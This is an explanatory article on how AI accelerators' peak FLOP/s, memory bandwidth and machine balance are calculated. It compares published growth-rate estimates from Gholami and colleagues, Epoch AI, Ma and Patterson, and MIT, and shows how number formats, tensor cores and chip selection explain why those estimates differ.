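# Growth rates of accelerator peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth

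## What peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and machine balance measure

An AI accelerator is a chip package used mainly for machine learning arithmetic. The best-known are NVIDIA's datacenter graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Inside the package, arithmetic units multiply and add numbers. Most of those numbers, such as a neural network's weights, are stored in DRAM, a dense and fairly cheap type of memory on separate dies, and the chip must fetch them before using them.

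A chip's datasheet lists its peak FLOP/s, the highest number of floating-point operations it can perform per second, and its memory bandwidth, the highest rate, in bytes per second, at which it can exchange data with its DRAM. Both have grown exponentially, but peak FLOP/s has grown faster. *Hitting the Memory Wall* (Wulf and McKee, 1995) gave this problem its name when the processors improving faster than their memory were ordinary microprocessors. For AI hardware, published estimates of the difference in growth rates range from mild to very large, partly because a single chip has several peak FLOP/s figures to choose from.

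### How the peak arithmetic figure comes about

Peak FLOP/s is calculated, without running a program, by multiplying the number of arithmetic units on the chip by the number of operations each unit completes per clock cycle and the number of clock cycles per second.

Take the H100, the datacenter GPU that NVIDIA announced in 2022. It has 132 identical blocks (NVIDIA's term is streaming multiprocessors), each with four tensor cores. A tensor core is a circuit that multiplies small matrices directly. According to the reference page *peak FLOPS*, each one completes 512 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the clock runs at 1.83 GHz. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so:

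132 × 4 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion = 989 trillion operations per second, or 989 TFLOP/s.

Peak arithmetic speed counts a multiply-add as two operations, so a program that cannot pair its additions with multiplications reaches at most half the peak. On NVIDIA's older Volta GPU, for example, the general arithmetic units reach 15 TFLOP/s on multiply-adds and 7.5 TFLOP/s on additions alone (Kwack, 2026, *Roofline Performance Model*).

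Calculating peak FLOP/s also requires the right clock speed, which can be lower than the card's stated maximum. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a contributor derived clock speeds from the published peaks. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, 312 TFLOP/s implies 1,410 MHz, exactly the published boost clock. For the PCIe card version of the H100, 756 TFLOP/s implies 1,620 MHz, because NVIDIA specifies a lower clock for tensor core work than the card's stated maximum of 1,755 MHz. Using the maximum clock would give about 820 TFLOP/s, which is 8% too high.

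Tensor cores only multiply matrices, and everything else runs on the chip's general arithmetic units. The peak of the H100's tensor cores is almost fifteen times the 67 TFLOP/s that its general units reach in 32-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA first built tensor cores into the V100, a Volta GPU, during the period that the growth estimates cover. A trend line that starts with general units and ends with tensor cores therefore includes a change in which units the peak describes.

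### Number formats, and dense and sparse figures

A number format is a way of storing a number in bits. FP32 takes 32 bits, or four bytes. BF16, a common choice for training neural networks, takes two bytes, and FP8 takes one. Each format divides its bits among a sign, an exponent that sets the range, and a mantissa that sets the precision. NVIDIA's H100 supports two versions of FP8, one with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and another with five and two, which covers a wider range but is less precise. Formats with fewer bits need smaller multipliers, so more multipliers fit on the chip. Going from BF16 to FP8 on the H100 doubles the peak arithmetic speed and halves the memory each number takes up.

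Sparsity doubles the quoted peak again. NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern of two in every four neighbouring values. The hardware does no more arithmetic per second, but the sparse figure includes the half of the operations that it skips. NVIDIA's H100 specification table lists this sparse figure for BF16, 1,979 TFLOP/s, with an asterisk. The dense figure, which assumes nothing about zeros, is half that, the 989 TFLOP/s derived above. Speeds here are dense unless marked sparse.

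### How the bandwidth figure comes about

Memory bandwidth is also a product, equal to the number of memory stacks times the data pins per stack times the bits per second each pin carries, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. The stacks are High Bandwidth Memory (HBM). Makers stack DRAM dies on top of one another and place them right beside the processor, where there is room for a very wide connection. GDDR, the cheaper alternative, uses separate memory chips on the circuit board with far fewer pins each.

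The A100 makes a clean example because NVIDIA publishes all the inputs. Its five stacks with 1,024 data pins each add up to 5,120 pins. The memory clock runs at 1,215 MHz and each pin carries two bits per cycle, so 2.43 billion bits per second:

5,120 × 2.43 billion ÷ 8 = 1,555 billion bytes per second, or 1.56 TB/s.

The H100 also has 5,120 pins. Its bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s is about 5.2 billion bits per second per pin, so the whole improvement came from the faster pins of a newer generation of HBM.

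Memory bandwidth doesn't have the ambiguity of peak FLOP/s, because it is measured in bytes per second regardless of number format. When two estimates for the same chips disagree, the FLOP/s figures are the first thing to check.

### Machine balance

Dividing peak FLOP/s by memory bandwidth gives the machine balance, in FLOP per byte. For the H100 in BF16:

989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 295 FLOP per byte.

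The H100's tensor cores could do 295 operations in the time the chip takes to fetch one byte from memory. Some papers use the inverse, bytes per FLOP, which falls as the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth grows. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (Prasanna, 2026) gives the H100's ratio as 0.00339 bytes per FLOP, which is about 1 ÷ 295.

The choice of format moves the result a great deal:

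| H100 peak used | Dense TFLOP/s | FLOP per byte | Bytes per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general units | 67 | 20 | 0.050 |
| BF16, tensor cores | 989 | 295 | 0.0034 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 591 | 0.0017 |

Mistaking the sparse BF16 figure for a dense one would also give 591. The FP8 row overstates the demand on memory bandwidth in one respect, because each FP8 value takes half as many bytes as a BF16 value. FLOP per value, which is machine balance times bytes per value, corrects for this.

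The table also explains why Kwack gives typical machine balance as only 5 to 10 FLOP per byte. That tutorial is for scientific computing, where 64-bit numbers are the norm. The H100's general units reach 34 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, which, divided by its memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, gives a balance of about 10 FLOP per byte.

The H100 comes in several versions with different machine balances. The figures so far, except for the PCIe card's clock, are for the SXM version, which goes into dedicated server boards. The H100 NVL has slower arithmetic and faster memory, and its BF16 balance is about 214. The PCIe card has about 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a balance of about 378. A preliminary NVIDIA white paper gave different figures for the SXM version, 1,000 TFLOP/s and 3 TB/s, for a balance of 333. From here on, "H100" means the SXM version with its final specifications.

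### The roofline model

Whether a balance of 295 is a problem depends on the computation. The standard tool for working this out is the roofline model, from Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*. A computation has to do some number of operations and move some number of bytes to and from DRAM. The operations take at least (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) seconds, and the transfers take at least (bytes ÷ bandwidth) seconds. If the chip can do both at once, the slower of the two sets the total time. Dividing the operations by that time gives the model's central formula:

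attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × bandwidth).

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a computation does per byte moved. On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, the line rises until it meets a flat ceiling, which gives the roofline model its name. The corner is at the machine balance. Below that intensity, memory bandwidth limits the speed and adding arithmetic units would change nothing, while above it the limit is peak arithmetic speed.

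The model assumes that fetching and computing overlap perfectly. With no overlap, the total time would be the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the longer one, so this assumption can underestimate the time by at most a factor of two. *All About Rooflines*, part of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this bound.

Arithmetic intensity varies widely between machine learning computations. For example, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in BF16 takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, or about 1.1 trillion. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which comes to 403 million bytes. The intensity is about 2,700 FLOP per byte, nine times the H100's balance. At the H100's peak rates, the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds and the memory traffic takes 0.12 milliseconds.

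Multiplying one such matrix by a single vector instead takes only 134 million operations, but the chip still has to read the whole matrix, about 134 million bytes, so the intensity is 1 operation per byte. Reading the matrix takes 40 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.14, so the H100 runs at no more than 3.35 of its 989 TFLOP/s. Doubling its memory bandwidth would halve the time, but doubling its peak arithmetic speed would not make this computation measurably faster.

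The two cases differ in how much the chip reuses the numbers it fetches. It uses each one in thousands of operations in the matrix-matrix product, but uses each weight in only one multiply-add in the matrix-vector product. Multiplying a batch of vectors by one shared matrix falls between these extremes. As long as the batch is small compared with the matrix, the BF16 intensity roughly equals the number of vectors. How To Scale Your Model therefore gives the simple rule that arithmetic becomes the limit on an H100 at a batch of about 300. The exact figure for the 8,192-wide matrix is 318, because the vectors also take some bandwidth.

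When a language model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) together, using matrix-matrix products. When it writes an answer for a single user, it produces one token at a time, using matrix-vector products. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) timed GPT-2, which generates text token by token, and BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, on an Intel server processor. GPT-2 took significantly longer, even though the two models have largely the same design and need a similar number of operations. Serving many users in one batch makes generation more like matrix-matrix work.

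These calculations assume that each matrix crosses the memory connection only once. Real chips process large matrices in tiles that fit into small, fast on-chip memories, and they fetch some tiles repeatedly, so the true intensity of a large product is lower than the ideal. Each on-chip memory also has its own bandwidth and balance, but machine balance as defined here refers only to DRAM.

### Stating growth rates

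Researchers usually estimate hardware growth with a log-linear fit. They plot the logarithm of each chip's peak FLOP/s or bandwidth against its release date and fit a straight line. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal multiples, so a straight line means a constant growth rate. If the slope is *b* per year in natural logarithms, the quantity grows by a factor of e^*b* each year and e^(2*b*) every two years, and it doubles every 0.693 ÷ *b* years.

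Authors report growth rates as factors over a fixed period, yearly percentages or doubling times. Gholami and colleagues report that peak FLOP/s grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years and DRAM bandwidth by a factor of 1.6. The yearly factor is the square root of the two-year factor, so peak FLOP/s grew by a factor of √3.0 = 1.73 a year, or 73%. Its doubling time was 2 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.0 = 1.26 years.

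| | Factor per two years | Per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3.0 | 73% | 1.26 years |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6 | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Machine balance | 1.9 | 37% | 2.2 years |

The last row follows from the other two. Machine balance is peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth, so its growth factor is the ratio of their growth factors: 3.0 ÷ 1.6 = 1.875. Subtracting the yearly percentages overstates the growth, giving 73 − 26 = 47 instead of the correct 37. The slopes do subtract, and the result is exact for ordinary least-squares fits if both lines use the same chips and dates. When the two lines come from different sets of chips, the quotient is only an approximation and doesn't describe any particular group of accelerators.

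Small differences in these rates compound quickly. Growth of 3.0× every two years becomes 59,000× over twenty years, while growth of 1.6× becomes 110×. Gholami and colleagues report similar, rounded totals of 60,000× and 100×.

A cruder method is to take two chips and compute the constant annual growth rate between them. Prasanna does this for dense BF16 from NVIDIA's A100 (2020) to its B200 (2025) and gets about 48% a year. Using sparse figures for both chips would give the same rate, because each is twice the dense figure. Using a dense figure for the A100 and a sparse one for the B200 would raise the rate to 70%.

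## The twenty-year estimate: compute tripling every two years while DRAM bandwidth grows 1.6-fold

The most quoted growth rates come from AI and Memory Wall, which Gholami and colleagues published in IEEE Micro in 2024. An earlier version appeared in March 2021 as a blog post from Berkeley's RISELab. They estimate that over twenty years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3.0-fold every two years, DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold, and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data, grew 1.4-fold (18% a year).

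The memory rate agrees well with other long-run data. The arithmetic rate is less reliable because much of it reflects a switch from general-purpose CPUs to AI accelerators.

### How Gholami and colleagues built the estimate

The comparison starts in 1998, when Yann LeCun and colleagues published LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. They reported how long it took to train on an R10000, a CPU used in Silicon Graphics servers. Gholami and colleagues therefore express the peak speed of later hardware as a multiple of the R10000's. Dividing every point by the same number moves the line down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, so the choice of unit does not affect the growth rate.

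The arithmetic line runs from there to recent AI accelerators. The other two lines show successive generations of memory and interconnect technology. Each growth rate comes from a linear regression through the points on the graph, and the paper gives no margins of error.

Like the other two totals, the twenty-year total for interconnect bandwidth is consistent with its growth rate. Growth of 1.4-fold every two years compounds to 29-fold over twenty years, and the paper reports 30-fold. This agreement adds little evidence, because the totals probably come from the same fitted lines. The totals are also sensitive to rounding in the rates. For DRAM bandwidth, any rate between 1.55 and 1.65 rounds to 1.6, and over twenty years those rates give anywhere from 80-fold to 150-fold growth.

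The totals for arithmetic and memory imply that machine balance, the ratio of peak FLOP/s to memory bandwidth, rose 600-fold over the twenty years. Arithmetic speed rose 2,000-fold relative to interconnect bandwidth, so splitting a model across several chips to get more memory bandwidth makes it depend on links whose bandwidth has grown even more slowly than memory bandwidth.

### The case for following the hardware people used

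Anyone who trained neural networks throughout this period switched from CPUs to GPUs and got much faster arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues put the peak speed of today's CPUs at about a tenth that of AI accelerators. They say this is because accelerator makers often leave out much of the cache hierarchy (the layers of on-chip memory that hold recently used data) to make room for more arithmetic units. CPUs do better on work limited by memory bandwidth. A trend for CPUs alone would miss this design change, which is a large part of why memory became the bottleneck.

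The same argument applies to number formats. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold increase in hardware speed. Neural networks train well in 16 bits, so they could benefit from this increase, even though a weather model that needs 64 bits could not.

Following the hardware in use also suits the paper's comparison between hardware and models. Between 2018 and 2022, the computation needed to train leading Transformer models, the type behind today's language models, grew 750-fold every two years, and their number of parameters grew 410-fold. The memory capacity of a single GPU only doubled every two years. To judge whether hardware kept up with this demand, it makes sense to count every improvement that developers could use, whatever its origin.

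The direction of the trend is also well supported. John Ousterhout warned in 1990 that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with CPU speed. *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* (McCalpin, 2021) put the growth of peak FLOP/s per processor socket at 50% to 60% a year and that of memory bandwidth at about 23%. At these rates, peak FLOP/s grows 2.3- to 2.6-fold every two years and bandwidth grows 1.5-fold. Although McCalpin studied supercomputers and other systems for scientific computing, the bandwidth figure is close to the 1.6-fold of Gholami and colleagues. Machine balance grows more slowly at McCalpin's rates than at theirs, by 1.5- to 1.7-fold every two years (22% to 30% a year).

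### How much comes from changing the type of processor

Comparing CPUs with CPUs gives a much lower rate for arithmetic. *The memory performance gap* sets Intel's Pentium Pro of 1996 beside AMD's EPYC 9755 of 2025. Peak speed per socket rose from 0.2 to 11,059 GFLOP/s (billions of operations per second), a factor of about 55,000, while memory bandwidth rose from 0.52 to 576 GB/s, a factor of about 1,100. Spread over 29 years, that works out as follows:

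| Pentium Pro to EPYC 9755 | Factor per two years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 2.1 | 46% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 27% |
| Machine balance | 1.3 | 14% |

Two chips are very little data for estimating a trend, but the long interval between them makes the result fairly robust. Replacing either chip with one twice as fast would change the two-year growth factor by only about 5%. The bandwidth growth rate matches the estimate of Gholami and colleagues almost exactly, so nearly all of the disagreement is about compute growth.

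Their own figures can explain most of this disagreement. The switch to accelerators and the switch to 16-bit numbers each raised peak FLOP/s roughly tenfold. Removing one of these gains from the 60,000-fold total leaves 6,000-fold, or 2.4-fold every two years, and removing both leaves 600-fold, or 1.9-fold every two years. The gains overlap, because part of accelerators' lead over CPUs comes from 16-bit arithmetic, so the rate without them should lie between those two figures, as the CPU rate of 2.1 does.

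This matters most for forecasts. Fitting a straight line through the whole period counts the switch to accelerators as part of steady growth, but developers who already train on accelerators can't make that switch again. Growth would continue at the same rate only if new changes of similar size kept coming, such as further moves to smaller number formats.

### Which number formats the arithmetic line uses

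Neither the paper's text nor its graph's caption gives the number format behind each arithmetic point. The data repository that Gholami and colleagues released with the paper doesn't either, because its tables cover AI models' parameters, required operations and training memory.

The rough calculation in the table below shows how much the format of the latest points could matter. The table starts in 1998 with the R10000, which can complete two floating-point operations per cycle and therefore has a peak of 0.4 GFLOP/s at 200 MHz. It ends in 2022 with the H100, using NVIDIA's peak speeds for different formats. TF32 is a reduced-precision format for tensor cores that still occupies 32 bits in memory.

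| H100 peak used | Dense TFLOP/s | Multiple of R10000 | Per two years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general units | 67 | 170,000 | 2.7 | 65% |
| TF32, tensor cores | 494 | 1.2 million | 3.2 | 79% |
| FP16, tensor cores | 989 | 2.5 million | 3.4 | 85% |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 4.9 million | 3.6 | 90% |

The published 3.0 lies between the first two rows. Measuring from the R10000's launch in 1996 lowers each two-year factor by 0.2 to 0.3, which puts 3.0 between TF32 and FP16 instead. A regression also uses all the points in the middle, so its slope isn't enough to identify the format of the last one. But the table shows that choosing a different format for one recent chip can move the estimate by more than the difference between 3.0 and McCalpin's upper figure of 2.6.

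### Whether the memory line describes real chips

A chip's memory bandwidth can grow at a different rate from the memory standard it uses. The standard limits the speed of each pin or stack, but the chipmaker chooses how many stacks to attach and how fast to run them. The H100's pins carry about 5.2 billion bits per second, although its generation of memory allows 6.4 billion. NVIDIA also increased bandwidth beyond the gains in each stack by going from four stacks on the V100 to eight on Rubin, its 2026 generation. That doubling contributed a factor of about 1.17 every two years over those nine years, which a trend line for the speed of a single stack would miss.

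This is a modest problem for the twenty-year rate. The comparison of two CPUs uses the bandwidth of actual processors and also gives 1.6-fold growth every two years. The bandwidth of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has grown somewhat faster since 2012, by 1.7- to 1.8-fold every two years between the chips compared below. If memory bandwidth had grown at that rate, and arithmetic speed 3.0-fold, machine balance would have grown 1.7- to 1.8-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

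### Ma and Patterson's comparison for 2012 to 2022

A more recent comparison uses only GPUs and one number format. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit FLOP/s of NVIDIA GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. The paper presents this as evidence of the memory wall, but the figures imply a much milder one than the twenty-year estimate does. Every two years, arithmetic speed grew 2.4-fold (55% a year), bandwidth 1.8-fold (33%) and machine balance only 1.4-fold (17%).

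Ma and Patterson name no chips and cite no source for these figures. The obvious candidates are the K20X, which NVIDIA launched at the end of 2012 for scientific computing, and the H100. The Next Platform (2022) made the same comparison and found that 64-bit speed had grown 22.9-fold on the general units, or 45.8-fold counting the H100's tensor cores. That calculation used early H100 figures of 30 and 60 TFLOP/s. With the final specifications, and 250 GB/s of bandwidth for the K20X, the growth is a little higher but still well below 80-fold:

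| 2012 to 2022 | 64-bit FLOP/s | Bandwidth | Machine balance | Balance per two years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Patterson | 80× | 17× | 4.7× | 1.36 | 17% |
| K20X to H100, tensor cores | 51× | 13× | 3.8× | 1.31 | 14% |
| K20X to H100, general units | 26× | 13× | 1.9× | 1.14 | 7% |

For the H100 to be 80 times faster with 17 times the bandwidth, the 2012 chip would need a 64-bit speed of 0.84 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 197 GB/s. The K20X doesn't match, with 1.31 TFLOP/s and 250 GB/s. NVIDIA's K10, also from 2012, doesn't match either. It has no dedicated 64-bit units and reaches only 0.19 TFLOP/s, which would make the H100 about 350 times faster.

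Fitted trends also give lower totals. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) finds that 64-bit speed doubled every 2.06 to 3.79 years and memory bandwidth roughly every 3.3 to 3.5 years. At those rates, speed grows 6- to 29-fold in a decade and bandwidth grows 7- to 8-fold. The data cover a different period, from the mid-2000s to 2025, but the 80-fold figure looks high by either method.

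Half of the growth in 64-bit speed in the middle row comes from the H100's tensor cores, which the K20X lacks, so the two chips' speeds aren't directly comparable even though both are 64-bit.

AI mostly uses formats smaller than 64-bit, and NVIDIA put much of its effort into those formats, so 64-bit peaks leave out the resulting gains. Over the same decade, The Next Platform calculates a 1,013-fold increase from 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X to sparse FP8 on the H100. The dense figure is about half that.

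Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth to keep growing. They point out that the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of DDR4, a standard type of server memory, fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. Expensive bandwidth gives chipmakers a reason to add arithmetic units rather than more bandwidth.

Recent chips don't support this prediction for every kind of arithmetic. According to *Don't Move the Data*, the 32-bit machine balance of NVIDIA's general units fell from 20 FLOP per byte on the H100 to 14 on the H200 and 10 on the B200. The H200 has the same 32-bit peak as the H100 but 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, and the B200 raises the peak to 80 TFLOP/s and the bandwidth to 8 TB/s. Since the K20X in 2012, 32-bit speed on the general units has grown 20-fold and bandwidth 32-fold, so any widening of the gap for AI work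 over that period must come from tensor cores and the smaller formats they use.

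## Epoch AI's estimate: growth with the number format held fixed

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives much slower growth than the twenty-year estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, measures how fast chips improve within one number format and treats the gain from switching formats as a separate step. It estimates that peak FLOP/s grows about 1.8-fold every two years (35% a year), memory bandwidth 1.4-fold (19%) and machine balance 1.3-fold (14%).

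The case for separating the formats is that each switch between formats happens only once, like the switch from CPUs to accelerators. A trend line that starts with FP32 on old chips and ends with FP16 on new ones spreads the gain from the switch over the whole period, so the growth rate depends on how long the period is. Suppose speed in every format grows 1.8-fold every two years, and one switch brings a further 8-fold gain. The combined rate is 2.7-fold every two years over a ten-year period, but 2.2-fold over a twenty-year period.

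According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to shrink further.

But most AI work no longer uses 32-bit arithmetic on general units, so the growth rate of 32-bit performance can miss the improvements that matter to developers. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT instead track the fastest arithmetic unit on each chip.

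### The 2023 study

The study covers 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, all common in notable machine learning experiments. The peak speeds are dense figures from the makers' datasheets. For comparison, Epoch AI analysed 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, most of which machine learning researchers did not commonly use.

The intervals in the table below come from bootstrapping. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples from their dataset, fitted a trend to each, and reported the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The growth factors and the last row are calculated from the published doubling times.

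| 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | Doubling time | Factor per two years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s, FP32 | 2.3 years (2.1 to 2.6) | 1.8 (1.7 to 1.9) | 35% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 years (3 to 5) | 1.4 (1.3 to 1.6) | 19% |
| Machine balance | 5.4 years | 1.3 | 14% |

The two fits use almost the same chips (45 for speed and all 47 for bandwidth), so their quotient describes this group fairly, but it is still quite uncertain. Machine balance grows only 1.1-fold every two years if the slowest speed growth in the intervals is paired with the fastest bandwidth growth, and 1.5-fold with the opposite pairing. The growth rates of Gholami and colleagues imply 1.9-fold, which is outside even this generous range. Over a decade, machine balance would rise 3.6-fold at Epoch's central rates and 23-fold at the rates of Gholami and colleagues.

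The larger set of GPUs gives a similar result. FP32 speed again doubled every 2.3 years, while bandwidth doubled every 3.6 years, so machine balance grew about 1.2-fold every two years (12% a year). The machine learning chips were faster than the typical GPU of their time but improved at a similar rate.

Most of the growth in FP32 speed came from fitting more transistors on each chip. Transistor counts doubled every 2.9 years, while clock speeds did not change significantly.

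NVIDIA's flagship datacenter GPUs fit this pattern less well. From the K20X in 2012 to the H100 in 2022, FP32 speed grew 1.8-fold every two years, as in Epoch's fit. But bandwidth grew nearly as fast, 1.7-fold every two years, so the FP32 balance rose only from about 16 to 20 FLOP per byte.

The mix of chips probably explains the difference. Epoch's dataset includes gaming and workstation cards, which mostly use GDDR rather than HBM. The fastest FP32 chip in the 2023 study is the L40, a GDDR card with about 90 TFLOP/s and 0.86 TB/s. Its balance is over 100 FLOP per byte, five times the H100's. Cards like this near the end of the period make bandwidth appear to lag further behind compute than it did on the chips used to train the largest models.

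### How large the format steps are

Epoch AI measured the steps by dividing each chip's peak in a smaller format by its FP32 peak. In the table below, INT8 and INT4 store whole numbers in 8 and 4 bits. The last column shows how long FP32 speed, doubling every 2.3 years, would take to grow by the average step.

| Format, on tensor cores | Average step over FP32 | Step on the H100 | Equivalent FP32 growth |
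|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5× | 7× | 5.3 years |
| FP16 | 8× | 15× | 6.9 years |
| INT8 | 13× | 30× | 8.5 years |
| INT4 | 18× | – | 9.6 years |

The study gives the equivalent growth as three to nine years. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because three years of growth at that rate would give only a 2.5-fold increase.

These averages come from very few chips, since the dataset had only seven with a tensor-core figure for 32-bit work, eight for FP16 and ten for INT8. The researchers also left out chips on which the smaller format was no faster, so the averages apply only to chips with dedicated support. Elsewhere the study puts the gain from moving to FP16 at roughly 10-fold instead of 8-fold and calls the estimate "very speculative".

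Using fewer bits accounts for only part of each step. Going from 32 to 16 bits would explain roughly a 2-fold gain, and the rest comes largely from tensor cores, which chipmakers introduced at about the same time.

The size of the step has also changed. In Epoch AI's current data, the FP16 peak of the tensor cores is about 8 times the FP32 peak on the V100 (2017), 16 times on the A100, 15 times on the H100 and 31 times on Blackwell Ultra (2025). NVIDIA has improved its tensor cores faster than its general units, so the FP32 trend plus a single 8-fold step would understate the growth of NVIDIA's 16-bit speeds. Fitting a separate trend to the tensor cores is a better way to hold the format fixed.

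### The 16-bit trend in the current database

Epoch has since expanded its dataset into a public database, which covers over 180 accelerators and was last updated on November 19, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch's main growth rate from this database is for 16-bit arithmetic. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) puts this rate at 36% a year, or 1.8-fold every two years, and reports a similar trend for 32-bit arithmetic.

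Rahman counts tensor cores as an additional improvement, so the 36% seems to describe general units, but the data behind it don't cleanly separate the two. For the H100, Epoch AI lists FP16 peaks of 130 TFLOP/s on general units and 990 TFLOP/s on tensor cores. For the B200, it lists the tensor-core peak of 2,200 TFLOP/s in both columns, which would make the B200's general units 17 times faster than the H100's.

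The tensor-core column avoids this problem. It has 59 entries from May 2017 to October 2025, and a log-linear fit gives growth of about 33% a year, or 1.8-fold every two years. This is good support for Epoch's general result, because the rate for 16-bit tensor cores is about the same as the rate for FP32. But the chips are widely scattered around the line, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 44% a year.

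The growth rate here also depends on which chips are included. From the V100 to Blackwell Ultra, the tensor cores' 16-bit speed grew by 45% a year, or 2.1-fold every two years. The fit across all makers shows slower growth, partly because it includes small, low-power cards such as NVIDIA's L2, from late 2023, which has a lower 16-bit peak than the V100 had in 2017. The fit also counts each version of a chip separately, and ten of the 59 entries are versions of the V100.

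One of Epoch AI's own figures conflicts with all of these. Its announcement of the database put growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year, excluding gains from tensor cores and smaller number formats. At that rate, arithmetic speed would have grown barely faster than memory bandwidth. The later estimate of 36% seems more reliable, because the announcement doesn't explain how Epoch calculated the 20% figure, and it is well below the 31% at the slow end of the 2023 interval.

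Epoch's database records memory bandwidth for each chip, but Epoch has not updated its published growth rate for bandwidth since 2023. With bandwidth growing at that rate of 19% a year and 16-bit speed at 36%, machine balance again grows 14% a year. The bandwidth figure may well be too low by now, because the fastest memory in the 2023 study was the H100's, at about 3.3 TB/s, and the B200 has 8 TB/s.

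Epoch also publishes a faster rate for arithmetic. In What you need to know about AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that "raw machine learning performance" per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which is 2.6-fold every two years. This probably refers to a field in the database called ML OP/s, which Epoch AI defines as a chip's highest speed in any format of 8 bits or wider. (Another field multiplies speed by the number of bits, so that a smaller format doesn't automatically score higher.)

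Dividing 2.6 by the 1.4-fold growth in bandwidth gives a machine balance that grows 1.8-fold every two years, close to the 1.9-fold growth reported by Gholami and colleagues. The match is rough because the two rates cover different periods and chips, but it suggests that Epoch's estimate of the gap is low mainly because it holds the number format fixed, not because its data are unusual.

### Which chips the database includes

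Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a chip qualifies for the chip database if someone used it to train a model in Epoch's separate database of notable AI models, or if its description, number formats or chip family make clear that its maker built it for machine learning. The chip database excludes CPUs, so Epoch's growth rates leave out the switch from CPUs to accelerators, which accounts for much of the growth in the twenty-year estimate.

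The specifications come from datasheets, and Epoch leaves a field blank if it has no figure. Some of these blanks affect the trends. For example, the published table of peak speeds has 16-bit tensor-core figures for seven Google TPUs but an FP32 figure for only one, TPU v2, so the 32-bit trend contains almost no information about TPUs.

The listed data fields include columns for 8-bit and 4-bit integers, but none for FP8 or 4-bit floating-point formats. This makes little difference for the H100, because its INT8 and FP8 peaks are the same. But readers can't use these fields to directly track a format such as NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format.

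### Total bandwidth of all chips shipped

All of these trends count each chip model once, however many units were sold. The AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and Epoch AI finds that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year, far faster than the trends for individual models.

Nearly all of the difference comes from growth in the number of chips. Even if the average chip's bandwidth had doubled every two years, the number of chips would have had to grow 2.9-fold a year for total bandwidth to grow 4.1-fold. The 4.1-fold rate therefore isn't evidence that memory technology is catching up with arithmetic.

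Epoch AI calculated the total by multiplying quarterly shipments by each chip's bandwidth, for chips designed by NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. The hardest part was separating the H100 from the H200, which has 43% more bandwidth, because NVIDIA's financial reports combine the two. Epoch AI modelled the changeover as an S-shaped curve, fitted to six pieces of public evidence such as production estimates and statements by NVIDIA's chief executive. Its 90% interval for the growth rate is 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The estimate covers shipped chips, including some that nobody has installed yet.

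Epoch tracks this total because memory bandwidth often limits how fast chips can run AI models, so it roughly indicates how much AI the world can serve. Total computing capacity has grown more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Together, the two rates would mean that the machine balance of all installed chips has been falling, even though the balance of new chip models rises in Epoch's trends. The move from the H100 to the H200 would have contributed, since the H200 has more bandwidth but the same arithmetic speed. But the totals may not cover exactly the same chips and dates, so a difference of this size is weak evidence of a fall.

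## The MIT estimate: the fastest arithmetic unit on NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT include tensor cores in their main trend because a developer who replaces an old GPU with a new one gets the new GPU's tensor cores too. Epoch AI treats tensor cores as a separate gain. For each GPU and bit width, the MIT team uses the peak speed of the chip's fastest arithmetic unit. By this measure, the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has grown 2.6-fold every two years (62% a year), memory bandwidth 1.5-fold (23%) and machine balance 1.8-fold (32.5%).

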